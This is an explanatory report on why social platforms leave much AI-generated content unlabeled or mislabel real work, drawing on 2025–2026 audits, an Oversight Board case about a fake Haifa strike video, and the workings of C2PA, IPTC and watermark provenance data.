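# Why platforms underlabel synthetic content and what mislabeling real work costs them

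## What AI labels are and the two ways they go wrong

An AI label marks a social media post as made or altered with artificial intelligence. On Meta's Facebook, Instagram and Threads, the label reads "AI info". LinkedIn puts a small icon in the corner of the picture, and YouTube shows a line of text under the video player. Platforms introduced these labels after generative AI, software that produces pictures, video or sound on request, became cheap to use and its output became hard to tell from recordings of real events. The EU's AI Act and Chinese rules also call for labels on some synthetic content.

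Platforms differ in whether they have rules on AI content and in how they define it. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the public rules of 40 large platforms between April and June 2025. Eighteen had rules on disclosing or labeling AI content, while thirteen had published nothing specific about how they govern it. Only nine defined AI content. TikTok counts any image, video or audio that machine learning generated or modified, while Pixiv, an art-sharing site, counts only work in which AI did all or most of the production. A hand-drawn figure on an AI-made background would be AI content on TikTok but not on Pixiv, so whether a label is missing depends partly on which platform's rule applies.

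### From the generator to the feed

Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a photorealistic picture of a flooded high street to post online. Before it is posted, the generator can add provenance data, which is machine-readable information about how the file was made. This data may be C2PA metadata (also called Content Credentials), which carries a cryptographic signature, or a plain metadata field defined by the press standards body IPTC. It may also be an invisible watermark, a signal hidden in the pixels. Some generators add no provenance data.

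Anything the person then does to the picture can change that data. Editing software may keep it, drop it or add to it. Meta's help pages give the example of a photo tool that uses AI to change an image's size or color, which may leave a signal in the file that the image was edited with AI. A camera photograph of a real flood can therefore reach Instagram with an AI signal while the picture of the invented flood has none.

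Labels can also come from the uploader, who usually knows best how the picture was made. YouTube's upload form has an "AI use" setting, and choosing yes adds a label, according to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*. Answering honestly takes a few seconds, but a person who wants viewers to believe the flood happened has an obvious reason to choose no.

The platform acts last. It can read the data in the file, and it can run a classifier, software that estimates from the content alone how likely it is that AI made it. It also knows which content its own AI tools made. Gao and colleagues found that nine platforms in the sample described reading signals in files and five described classifiers. On its help page, Meta concedes the limit of reading file data: "Not all AI content contains the information needed to identify it." If the platform judges that a post contains AI content, it decides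 where to put the label and whether its ranking software, which picks the posts for each user's feed, should treat the post differently.

A platform that uses all these routes labels a post when any of them is positive. The invented flood goes unlabeled only if the file's data is missing or unread, the uploader doesn't declare it and the classifier misses it. A real post is mislabeled if just one route gives a false positive. Each added route therefore reduces missing labels but can increase wrong ones. In 2025 few platforms used all the routes. Pinterest read file signals and ran classifiers but had no rule asking users to declare AI content. YouTube asked for declarations and read file signals but did not describe a classifier.

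### Kinds of label

A creator-applied label appears when the uploader declares the use of AI. A platform-applied label is added by the platform, based on data in the file or its own detection. Fourteen of the 40 platforms had rules on declaring AI use, though two of these only encouraged it, and thirteen applied labels themselves. Most of the large platforms require declarations only for realistic content. YouTube requires one when AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never happened. It exempts beauty filters, color adjustment and creators cloning their own voice.

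The two kinds also differ in who makes the final decision. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, since May 2026 the platform has added a label when a creator doesn't say whether they used AI and YouTube's systems detect significant photorealistic AI use. The creator can remove that label unless the content came from YouTube's own AI tools, its C2PA data marks it as fully AI-generated, or YouTube applied the label after a manual review. TikTok creators cannot remove an automatic label. Gao and colleagues found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that described an appeal for human-made work wrongly labeled as AI.

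Where a label appears matters as much as where it comes from. When YouTube began labeling in 2024, it put the notice in the expanded description of most videos, where viewers had to click to find it. It put labels on the player only for sensitive subjects such as health, news, elections and finance. Not until 2026 did it move the label for realistic AI content to directly below the player, or onto the picture for Shorts. Labels for unrealistic or slightly altered content stayed in the description. Meta bases placement on whether AI created or only modified the content. If the file's signals indicate that AI created it, "AI info" appears on the post, and if they indicate that AI only modified it, the information is in the options menu.

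Very few people look for such information. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that Instagram users viewed the label more than a trillion times over 29 days in October 2024 and acted on it, for example by clicking, just over 60 million times. That is about six actions for every 100,000 views. A notice that requires a click will reach hardly anyone.

Labels also differ in what they describe. A process label describes how content was made ("AI-generated"), while a harm label warns that it may deceive ("manipulated", "could mislead people"). *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in survey experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one post, with or without a label, containing an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief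 in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations and a "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label that combined "generated using artificial intelligence" with a warning that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34.

So viewers treat a label that only describes how an image was made as a mild reason to doubt it. That doubt was deserved in these experiments, which used only misleading images. But Wittenberg and colleagues point to earlier work on news headlines, in which an AI label reduced perceived accuracy whether the headline was true or false. If photographs work the same way, wrongly labeling a real one makes viewers less likely to believe something true.

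Platforms' labels mostly describe how content was made, but platforms often decide when to require a label based on the risk of deception. YouTube's rule does this, as did the recommendation behind Meta's labels. In February 2024 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on a clip of President Biden that someone had edited to suggest inappropriate behavior. It advised Meta to label altered media that could mislead instead of removing it. The label Meta then introduced, "AI info", covers a harmless synthetic landscape but would not cover the Biden clip, because that clip was edited without AI.

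A newer type of label applies to whole accounts. When Instagram introduced an "AI creator" label in May 2026, it said the label would not affect distribution. Accounts built around an AI-generated person must now carry an "AI-generated profile" label or lose recommendations and the income they bring, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. People who use AI tools but appear as themselves do not need this label.

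### Two errors and who bears them

Underlabeling means leaving AI-made content without a label that the platform's own rules or the law require. Mislabeling means putting an AI label on work that a person made, or made with only trivial AI editing. The two errors harm different people.

Underlabeling harms viewers and the public. Someone who takes the invented flood for a real one may avoid the town, share the picture or send money to a false appeal. The stakes are higher in wartime. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), which decided a case from the 2025 war between the two countries, called on Meta to give users details about the origin of media at scale, invest in stronger detection and write separate rules for AI content. Over time, underlabeling also does a broader harm that no particular person can make the platform pay for. Sam Gregory, who directs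 the human rights organization Witness, described it to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, as "the erosion of trust in visual truth itself".

Mislabeling real work immediately harms one identifiable person. A photographer whose picture carries "AI info" has to explain to followers and clients that the picture is real. Since 2 December 2026, Meta has also limited the reach of realistic content that it detects as AI-made and the creator has not declared. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, quotes Instagram's admission that "our systems may not always get this right". According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, a creator can regain eligibility for recommendations by declaring that the content is AI-made or by asking for a review. A photographer whose real picture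 was flagged may well find it quicker to make a false declaration than to ask for a review.

Mislabeling also hurts the platform itself, though later and in ways that are harder to measure. Photographers and illustrators may post less or leave, and users who have seen the label on pictures they know to be real have reason to ignore it on others. Platforms do hear about these mistakes, because creators see a wrong label on their own work immediately and complain, while viewers fooled by a synthetic video don't know there is anything to complain about. This difference alone would probably make platforms more careful about mislabeling than about underlabeling, even if underlabeling does the public more harm.

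Revenue also influences these decisions. Most large social platforms charge users little or nothing and sell advertisers space among the posts. Their revenue is roughly the hours people spend on the platform, times the ads shown per hour, times the price per ad. Some platforms, including YouTube, give popular creators a share. A synthetic video that keeps people watching earns as much as a filmed one. Labels could reduce viewing time if people scroll past videos they know are synthetic, or protect it if people would otherwise tire of being fooled. Labels could also raise ad prices if advertisers dislike appearing next to fakes. Whether labels raise or lower revenue overall is not obvious in advance and may differ between platforms.

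### The promises of 2024

The labels now in use date from a series of announcements in 2024. In February Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Good Morning America that Meta would label images from OpenAI, Midjourney and other companies on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. He conceded that the labels would not be a "perfect solution". Meta planned to rely on metadata that Google, OpenAI, Adobe and others were preparing to add to their images. The labels began to appear in May.

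YouTube started requiring creators to declare realistic synthetic content that same year. The company put off penalties, saying only in *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* that it would look at enforcement in the future against people who consistently failed to declare.

In *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (9 May 2024), TikTok announced automatic labeling of uploads that arrive with Content Credentials from other companies' tools. It had already required creators to label realistic AI content for over a year, and more than 37 million creators had used its labeling tool since the previous autumn. TikTok warned that the increase in automatic labels "may be gradual at first", because it could recognize only files that carried the data.

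LinkedIn began tagging AI images using the same kind of data. Users could tap the icon for more information about the picture, Social Media Today reported. Patrick Corrigan, LinkedIn's vice president for digital safety, said in May that the company wanted a trusted experience "so everyone can accurately identify AI-generated images and video". Partnership on AI's *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media* reports that the engineers then had to choose which technical details would help readers, and found that small changes in wording could alter how people understood those details.

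Platforms have labeled a large volume of content since then. Meta counted over 330 million labeled items on Instagram in those 29 days of October 2024, and the industry coalition C2PA puts TikTok's running total at more than 3 billion. But neither figure comes with a count of all the AI content uploaded, so nobody can calculate what share went unlabeled. Outside testers have tried to estimate that share by posting synthetic images and videos and checking whether platforms label them. In Indicator's first audit, in 2025, five platforms labeled only about a third of the test posts.

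### Cannot or will not

Representatives of Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the audit and described labeling as a work in progress. Brendan Quinn, managing director of IPTC, attributes the shortage of labels to the platforms' priorities. He said they have the talent to read the data and "simply need the will to prioritize it". Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, also told Indicator that disclosure was not the platforms' highest priority. Both men have a stake, since IPTC maintains one of the metadata standards that Quinn wants platforms to read and Farid co-founded a company that sells deepfake detection. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with the companies, said that if there are genuine technical blockers, the companies should name them so that others can help.

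If platforms underlabel for technical reasons, missing labels should cluster where a file arrives without usable provenance data and the platform must rely on a classifier alone. If they underlabel by choice, labels should also be missing where that data is intact, or where the platform's own AI tool made the picture and the platform didn't need to detect anything. Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, which is hard to explain as a technical problem.

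A classifier estimates the probability that a post is synthetic, and someone at the company decides how high that probability must be before the post gets a label. Lowering the threshold catches more synthetic posts but also mislabels more real photographs. The classifier's imprecision is a technical limit, but whoever sets the threshold decides how much of the resulting harm falls on viewers, who see synthetic posts without labels, and how much falls on photographers, whose real work is labeled as synthetic.

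## How much synthetic content carries no label

To estimate how much AI content goes unlabeled, outside researchers have either uploaded AI files themselves or sampled what platforms show users.

In an upload test, the researcher knows that every file is synthetic, so every post should have a label. The test measures how well a platform recognizes files from a few popular tools when nobody has tried to hide their origin. It cannot show how much unlabeled synthetic content people come across, because ordinary uploaders use many more tools, and some of them declare that they used AI while others remove the data that identifies a file as synthetic.

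In a field sample, researchers collect posts that a platform shows its users, decide by eye which are synthetic, and count how many of those carry labels. This comes closer to what people see. But the researchers don't count fakes they mistake for real posts, so a field sample misses the most convincing fakes, where a label would matter most.

### Search results and AI-only accounts in 2025

In June 2025, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues searched TikTok and Instagram for the research group AI Forensics, using thirteen hashtags, such as #health, #history, #pope and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland (*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, 2025). They examined the top 30 results of each search. Two people judged every post separately, using software that hid labels and hashtags so that these could not influence them. After a practice round, they disagreed on about 4% of posts and settled those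 cases by discussion.

About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, although none of the searches were for AI content. More than 80% of that imagery was photorealistic, which TikTok's rules require creators to declare. Of the synthetic videos collected on 16 June, 58% had neither a label nor any mention of AI in the caption or hashtags. For a second collection ten days later, the published text gives 41%, but its figures for the three countries imply about 60%, so the 41% is probably an error.

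The country rates are also unstable because the samples are small. On 26 June, 62% of the synthetic videos in the Spanish results had a TikTok label, against 6% in the Polish results, and neither country had more than 62 synthetic results in all. On Instagram, the researchers found only thirteen synthetic posts, three of them labeled, which is too few to give a useful rate. Instagram's website did not show AI labels at the time.

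Creators did almost all of the labeling on TikTok. Only one video had a label added by TikTok itself, although the company reported labeling more than four million AI videos within a year. Of the videos that mixed AI imagery with ordinary footage, 17% had a label, compared with 53% of fully synthetic videos.

Two of the clips that turned up show how a disclosure can fail to reach viewers. One, an Instagram Reel, contained fake street interviews with Iranians after an imagined fall of their government. Its caption opened with "EXCLUSIVE: Interviewing Iranians" and mentioned AI only in a hashtag, which viewers saw only if they expanded the text. The other showed a nuclear-style explosion. Its creator posted it on YouTube with an AI disclosure, but someone reposted it on TikTok, without any label, as real footage from Iran.

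AI Forensics followed this with a much larger sample. From 13 August to 13 September 2025, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Accounts*, monitored 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing but AI videos. They found these accounts by setting up a new TikTok account, watching AI videos to the end and skipping everything else, until TikTok recommended more and more such accounts. Because almost all the posts were AI content, the researchers could check the labels on about 25,000 of them without judging each video separately.

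The researchers found that 55.4% of the posts had no label or disclosure. Creators had labeled 30.3%, and another 11.7% mentioned AI only in the caption or hashtags. TikTok had added its own label to 1.4%. A further 293 posts contained a hidden marker, which the researchers interpreted as meaning that TikTok's system had checked the video and wrongly concluded that it was not AI.

Only 10% of the accounts labeled their posts consistently, about 30% never did, and the rest labeled some posts but not others. People who had used the label before must have known it existed, so ignorance of the rule can't explain most of the missing labels. Carelessness or a belief that labels reduce views might explain them. The researchers also found videos whose AI hashtags disappeared for a day and then came back.

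The sample came from TikTok's recommendations to a single account, set up in Italy and trained to like AI videos. It covers accounts that mass-produce AI videos, some of them making several a day, so the labeling rate among ordinary users who occasionally post synthetic content could be higher or lower.

### Uploading files known to be synthetic

In autumn 2025, in the first of its two upload tests, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labeled only 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Of the AI videos, TikTok labeled only those made with its own in-app tool. This fits AI Forensics' earlier finding that TikTok's own labels were almost absent on posts outside a test.

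A platform may recognize a synthetic file in an upload test and still not label it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main promoters of the C2PA standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally and don't show it to users. An upload test can't distinguish these platforms from ones that never read the data. The difference matters for explaining why labels are missing, because whether to label a file the platform has already recognized is a product decision.

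Indicator repeated the test in 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, posted on the same five platforms. Indicator reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first test.

Whether a file was labeled depended on the tool that made it, the platform and even the device used to upload it. Some failures began before the file reached a platform. Meta did not seem to be attaching Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai generator, although it sits on the steering committee of the coalition that promotes them. Google had become more consistent about adding C2PA data, so the platforms' improvement may be partly due to better-marked files.

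This also limits how far the two tests can be compared. A platform's score depends heavily on which tools the tester picks, so a different mix of files could raise or lower it without any change at the platform. Still, the two tests are the closest thing available to a before-and-after measurement, because the same organization tested the same five platforms within about a year.

The upload tests used easy cases. The files came from large companies that have promised to mark their output, and Indicator notes that labeling known AI content should be simple compared with catching people who use tools that leave no mark. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Harris has long argued for binding rules, but Meta's score of 15 out of 105 on images is hard to defend as the best a company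 of its size could do, especially when some of the images came from its own generator.

### The Haifa video

A case the Oversight Board decided in March 2026 shows how a synthetic video could get past all of Meta's checks. On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that called itself a news source posted a video of wrecked buildings and smoke, with text that read "Live now" and named the Israeli city of Haifa. The video was AI-made, and the news agency Agence France-Presse identified a nearly identical one from TikTok as fake. The user who posted it was in the Philippines. The page had 161,000 followers, and the post received more than 700,000 views.

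Several commenters pointed out that the video was AI-generated. Six users reported it nine times in total, but Meta's automated systems did not pass the reports to a human reviewer. On the day of the post, a misinformation classifier placed the video in the queue for outside fact-checkers. None of them reviewed it, which was normal because Meta flags far more posts than fact-checkers can handle.

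The video did not get an AI label either. The Oversight Board found that Meta could automatically add its "AI info" label only to still images, by reading their metadata. Video and audio got the label only if the uploader declared the use of AI, which someone passing off a fake strike as live news would not do. Meta also had a stronger label, "High Risk AI", for synthetic content likely to deceive the public on an important matter. But only its in-house policy staff could apply that label, after someone escalated the post to them, and nobody did.

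Meta explained in *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) that it removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, and that this video did not break the rule. Its policy staff considered a label only after the Board had taken the case in November, and decided that too much time had passed for one to be useful. The Board's own search had found several versions of the video on Meta's platforms weeks after the original post, all unlabeled.

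The Board agreed that Meta did not have to remove the video but ruled that Meta should have given it the "High Risk AI" label. It described Meta's labeling system as "overly dependent on self-disclosure" and on reviews that rarely happen. The Board accepted that metadata is often missing but said Meta still had a duty to build a better system.

The decision also shows how little the uploader risked. Meta told the Board that it penalizes users for not declaring AI content only after repeated failures, and only when staff have escalated the matter. The page was also eligible to earn money through Stars, a Facebook program for paying creators. When the Board asked who was behind the page, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts for misrepresenting their identity, using abusive tactics to gain engagement and having links to a disabled account, which removed the page and the video. Meta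 could have removed them this way in June 2025 without knowing whether the video was synthetic.

Meta had 60 days to reply to the Board's seven recommendations and did so on 8 May 2026. Board co-chair Khaled Mansour gives the Board's view of the reply in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*. Meta declined to write a separate set of rules for AI content. It said its existing crisis procedures already covered one recommendation, on spotting dangerous misinformation without waiting for outside partners to report it. It counted three as partly implemented and said it was exploring stronger Content Credentials, better detection tools and more robust watermarks.

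Meta was still assessing whether it could carry out the remaining two recommendations, which were to use the "High Risk" labels more often and to publish the penalties for failing to declare AI. They are the most relevant to cases like Haifa, where the uploader lies and staff have to step in. According to Mansour, some of the Board's earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years.

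### The August 2026 sample

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues took the most thorough field sample so far in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). At the end of August 2026 they used new accounts to search Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and kept 10,722 public posts. On Instagram and YouTube they collected only short videos. Fifteen of the search words were about subjects where deception can harm the public, such as "war", "storm", "migrants" and "police". The other five, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai", were about AI itself.

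Three of the researchers then examined a random subset of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. They judged 177 to be wholly or partly generated or manipulated. Of these, 75 were deepfakes under EU law's definition, meaning realistic synthetic content that viewers could take for authentic. The searches on risky subjects produced 43 of the deepfakes, and only 14 of those (33%) had an AI label. That count includes labels from both creators and platforms, because X and YouTube don't show who added a label.

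The deepfakes with visible view counts had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a few had reached very large audiences. Those figures include labeled deepfakes and ones from the AI searches. They are also high partly because the researchers collected what the platforms were recommending, and a typical deepfake probably gets far fewer views. The posts included fabricated war footage, many AI depictions of politicians, and compilations of ordinary clips that hid a deepfake segment. When the researchers checked two to four weeks later, only four of the 75 deepfakes had disappeared, so the platforms were not removing most of what they had left unlabeled.

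For the full set of 10,722 posts the researchers could not say which were synthetic, but they could count the labels:

| Platform | Posts with an AI label, risky subjects | Posts with an AI label, AI search words | Labels visible without opening the description | Labels added by creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 60% | 42% |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 100% | 37% |
| X | 1% | 18% | 100% | unknown |
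| YouTube | 5% | 33% | 82% | unknown |

The first two columns of figures do not show which platforms label most diligently, because X may label its synthetic posts less often than Instagram does or may have fewer of them. Ranking the platforms requires the labeling rate among posts known to be synthetic. In the annotated subset, that rate ranged from 20% to 50% across the four platforms for posts on risky subjects. But the subset has an average of only eleven such deepfakes per platform, so one more label would raise a platform's rate by about nine percentage points.

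On Instagram, 40% of the labels appeared only in the post's description, and on YouTube 18% did. According to Meta's figures from 2024, hardly anyone clicks through to read such information, so the share of deepfakes that viewers would have recognized from a label may be well below 33%.

On average, 9% of the posts on risky subjects had a label. In the annotated subset, labeled deepfakes made up 14 of 400 such posts, or 3.5%. If the subset is typical, more than half of the labels on these subjects went to posts that were not deepfakes, such as cartoons, fantasy scenes and other content that few people would mistake for a recording. This is likely because people who make obviously artificial videos declare the use of AI and leave the file's data alone, while someone faking war footage has reason to hide the use of AI and alter the data.

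Posts from the AI searches were labeled much more often, which fits this explanation, since a creator who writes "madewithai" under a video is already being open about using AI. Even these posts often lack the platform's label. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a 2025 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, in which M. Kuipers looked only at posts with AI hashtags and found platform labels on 52% of the YouTube Shorts and 38% of the TikTok videos.

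### How far to trust the 33%

The figure comes from 43 posts. If they were a simple random sample of all such deepfakes, the true labeling rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. But the posts were found using particular search words on particular days, so they were not a random sample of everything on the four platforms. The finding that most of these deepfakes had no label is fairly safe, though the exact share is uncertain.

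The annotators also had trouble agreeing. In the main part of the subset, two people judged each post, and on 17% of posts they initially disagreed about whether the content was generated or manipulated. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.68 both for this question and for whether a synthetic post was a deepfake. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A score of 0.68 is usually considered substantial agreement, but it still leaves much room for dispute over borderline posts, and the annotators had to settle every disagreement by discussion.

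AI Forensics reported only about 4% disagreement in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. When three quarters of the posts are plainly not AI, two people will agree most of the time even if they are poor at spotting fakes, so kappa is the better measure. Rijsbosch and colleagues also used a more elaborate set of categories. Synthetic video may also have become harder to recognize in the fourteen months between the samples, though neither study tested this.

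The annotators called a post synthetic only if they could point to clear signs, so they probably missed some good fakes. Five posts that they marked as unclear or as showing no signs of AI had an AI label from the platform. The researchers spent a long time on each of these and couldn't tell whether it was a fake that the annotators had missed or a real video with a wrong label.

### Whether labeling has improved

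Platforms label more AI content automatically than they did in 2025, and TikTok is the clearest example. In 2025, its own systems added one label in the AI Forensics search sample and 347 in the account sample, compared with 7,630 added by creators. In August 2026, creators accounted for only 37% of TikTok's labels. The samples differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large change.

The Oversight Board had found that Meta could not label video without a declaration, but in a separate test in September 2026, Instagram automatically labeled most of the AI videos that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded. That is a marked change from Indicator's result of 15 in 105, although the researchers used different tools and far fewer files.

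In the field sample, the share of posts with a label rises steadily with upload date and jumps sharply for YouTube in the third quarter of 2026, soon after it introduced its own detection system. This is weaker evidence that platforms are catching a larger share of AI uploads, because a growing volume of those uploads would produce the same rise even if they weren't.

We have no earlier figure for deepfakes on risky subjects to compare with the 33%. AI Forensics found a disclosure rate of about 40% on TikTok in June 2025, but its measure was broader and more lenient because it counted all AI imagery and accepted a hashtag as disclosure. On a similarly broad measure, Rijsbosch and colleagues found a label or a visible mark in the picture, such as a generator's logo, on 58% of the AI-generated and 3D-rendered posts in their subset. That subset included posts found by searching for AI, where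 labels are common, so the gap between 40% and 58% probably overstates the improvement.

The most recent count, from October 2026, covers advertisements, which platforms handle separately from users' posts. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands by Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software. About one ad file in eleven contained AI media, and 70% of that media looked realistic. Only two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed the use of AI. Resemble AI has a commercial interest in finding undetected fakes, and some of its flags may be wrong, but even if half were, the disclosure rate would still be about one in 800. Unlike the page behind the Haifa video, these uploaders are established brands that pay Meta for the space, so Meta knows whom to ask about AI use.

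## How provenance data is written, lost and read

If the person who posts the picture of the invented flood doesn't declare it synthetic, the platform has to work that out from the file. It can do so without guessing if the generator added provenance data and the data is still there when the file arrives. The IPTC source type, the signed C2PA record and the invisible watermark differ in how well they survive ordinary handling and in how much a platform can conclude from them.

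### A plain field and a signed record

An image file can hold text that viewers don't see, such as the date, the camera model and the photographer's name. One field in this text is the IPTC source type. A generator that follows the standard fills it with the fixed term "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", which means that a trained algorithm made the picture. Another term covers pictures that are only partly AI-generated.

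Software can read the field almost instantly. But it is ordinary unsigned text, so anyone can write, change or delete it, and the file doesn't record who did. The term is still fairly good evidence of AI use, because few people would falsely mark their own photograph as synthetic. But editing programs can also write the field after a small AI edit, as many photographers found out in 2024.

C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, adds a signature. A record begins as a list of statements called assertions. One assertion might identify the program that created the file and give the source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", a term C2PA borrows from IPTC. Another holds a hash, a short string that the software calculates from the picture's content. Changing even one pixel gives a different hash. The software bundles the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key, a code that only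 the signer has. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest, which the software usually embeds in the file.

A platform checks the manifest by recalculating the hash from the file it received. If the result matches the hash in the manifest, the picture has not changed since the signing. The platform then checks the signature with the signer's public key and looks the signer up on a list of trusted companies. If all these checks pass, the platform knows that OpenAI, for example, signed the manifest, that nobody has altered it since, and that it belongs to this picture.

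When someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program signs a new manifest that lists the edits and includes the old manifest as an "ingredient". Over several edits, these manifests build up a history of the file. According to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*, the company began attaching this data automatically to AI-made and AI-edited files across its programs in August 2026. The history can still have gaps, and C2PA notes that it may not show a crop made in a program without C2PA support.

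A valid signature shows who vouched for a record's statements, but the statements may still be false. If a company's software records a generated picture as a photograph, by mistake or on purpose, the record will pass every check. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski et al., 2026) examines the specifications and advises against relying on them yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. That warning matters most when someone uses a record to prove that a photograph is real. The risk is smaller for AI labels, because OpenAI, for example, has little to gain from signing a false claim that it generated a picture.

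### The watermark, and what a missing signal means

A watermark is part of the picture itself. The generator changes many pixels in a pattern too faint for people to notice, and matching detection software looks for it. Google's watermark, SynthID, should survive edits such as cropping, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*.

The trade-off for this durability is less detail. A watermark typically shows only that a particular system produced the content, and a platform can find it only with the matching detector. In early 2026 a Google manager conceded that the company's check worked only for Google's own output. By September, Rijsbosch and colleagues could use Google's Gemini to look for SynthID, and they found it in images from OpenAI and Runway as well as Google's. They could also check images on a public OpenAI page.

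Some generators also print a visible logo on the picture, which people can read without the platform's help if they notice it. In the August 2026 field sample, 31 of the 141 posts that the researchers judged to be AI-generated or 3D-rendered had a logo or some other mention of AI in the picture. On 14 of those 31, the only mark was a small Gemini sign in the bottom right corner.

A platform that finds none of these signals learns very little. The file may come from an ordinary camera, from a generator that adds no provenance data, or from a generator whose data was lost before the platform checked the file. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials is "Maybe", and it warns against assuming anything from their absence alone. So a platform can use provenance data to add an AI label but not to certify that an unlabeled post is real.

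### What ordinary handling does to the data

Most provenance data is lost without any intent to deceive. Suppose the flood picture leaves the generator with all three signals, and someone saves it, sends it to a friend and posts it. Which signals remain depends on how they save, send and post it.

| What happens to the file | IPTC source type | C2PA record | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
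| Saving with the generator's download button | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Right-clicking on the web page and saving | May be lost | Lost in a test with Sora | Should survive |
| Taking a screenshot | Lost | Lost | May survive |
| Cropping in a program without C2PA support | Depends on the program | Lost, or no longer matches the picture | Usually survives |
| Uploading to a social platform | Usually lost | Usually lost | Survived in a 2026 test |

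The right-click result comes from The Decoder, whose reporter saved a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, with the download button and by right-clicking. Only the copy from the download button had Content Credentials, probably because the web page shows a separate preview copy and right-clicking saves that one. Few users would guess that the copies differ.

A screenshot is a new file that the phone makes from whatever is on the screen, so none of the original file's metadata carries over. A watermark may survive because it is in the pixels, although a small or blurry screenshot may weaken it.

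Uploading does the most damage to provenance data. Platforms compress each upload into several smaller versions for different screens and connections, and their software often drops the metadata. Dropping some of it protects privacy, because photo files can include the place where someone took the picture. The software may also lack support for Content Credentials, as *Durable Content Credentials* notes. Its publisher, the Content Authenticity Initiative, is an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard.

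A platform that wants to keep the C2PA record when it compresses a file has to check the old record, write a new one that includes it as an ingredient, and sign the new one. The standard provides for this, but it takes real engineering. Copying the old record into the compressed version would not work, because compression changes the pixels. The hash would no longer match, and the record would look as if someone had tampered with the file.

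Lost provenance data can be recovered if the generator keeps a copy of the manifest in an online database. Software can then find the copy through a watermark or a fingerprint, which is a code calculated from how the content looks. This works only if the platform looks the file up. The Content Authenticity Initiative agrees with critics that neither signed metadata nor a watermark is enough alone, and recommends combining them.

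### One Sora video on eight platforms

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested what platforms do with a file whose provenance data is intact. Reporters made one video with Sora and confirmed that it had Content Credentials, which included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They posted it on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube with the default settings.

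All eight platforms removed the Content Credentials, and none gave users another way to see them. Only YouTube told viewers anything, by putting the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the video's description, which viewers had to click to open. The notice did not mention AI.

One video can't show how often a platform labels synthetic content. But all eight platforms removed the provenance data from the same file, which suggests that the removal is part of routine processing. YouTube's notice also suggests that a platform can use the data before discarding it, although the Post could not see which signal YouTube had used.

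Only some of the platforms that left out labels had promised to add them. TikTok and LinkedIn had announced that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, so their failure to do so is hard to excuse. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and Snapchat seemed to have no connection with the standard. Google, which helps to lead the coalition behind the standard, told the Post that adoption would take time.

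The Post also found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible logo nor Content Credentials, and that OpenAI kept its watermark detector for internal use. OpenAI seems to have added the credentials since then. A video that Rijsbosch and colleagues made with Sora 2 through OpenAI's developer website in September 2026 had valid ones.

### Seventeen files on four platforms

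That video was one of 17 files in an upload experiment on 21 September 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and a hyperrealistic video of a person walking down a street. Some tools could make only one of the two, which left nine images and eight videos. The researchers checked every file for metadata, Content Credentials, SynthID and OpenAI's watermark before uploading it.

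Eleven files had valid Content Credentials. The image from Meta AI had the plain IPTC field but no C2PA record. Three files, from the video tools Kling and HappyHorse, had a different plain tag that read "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. The two files from Luma had only a visible logo.

The researchers posted the files from an empty account with standard settings, waited 24 hours and recorded which posts had an automatic label. YouTube accepted only the videos, so there were 59 uploads in all. The platforms labeled 36 of them, or 61%.

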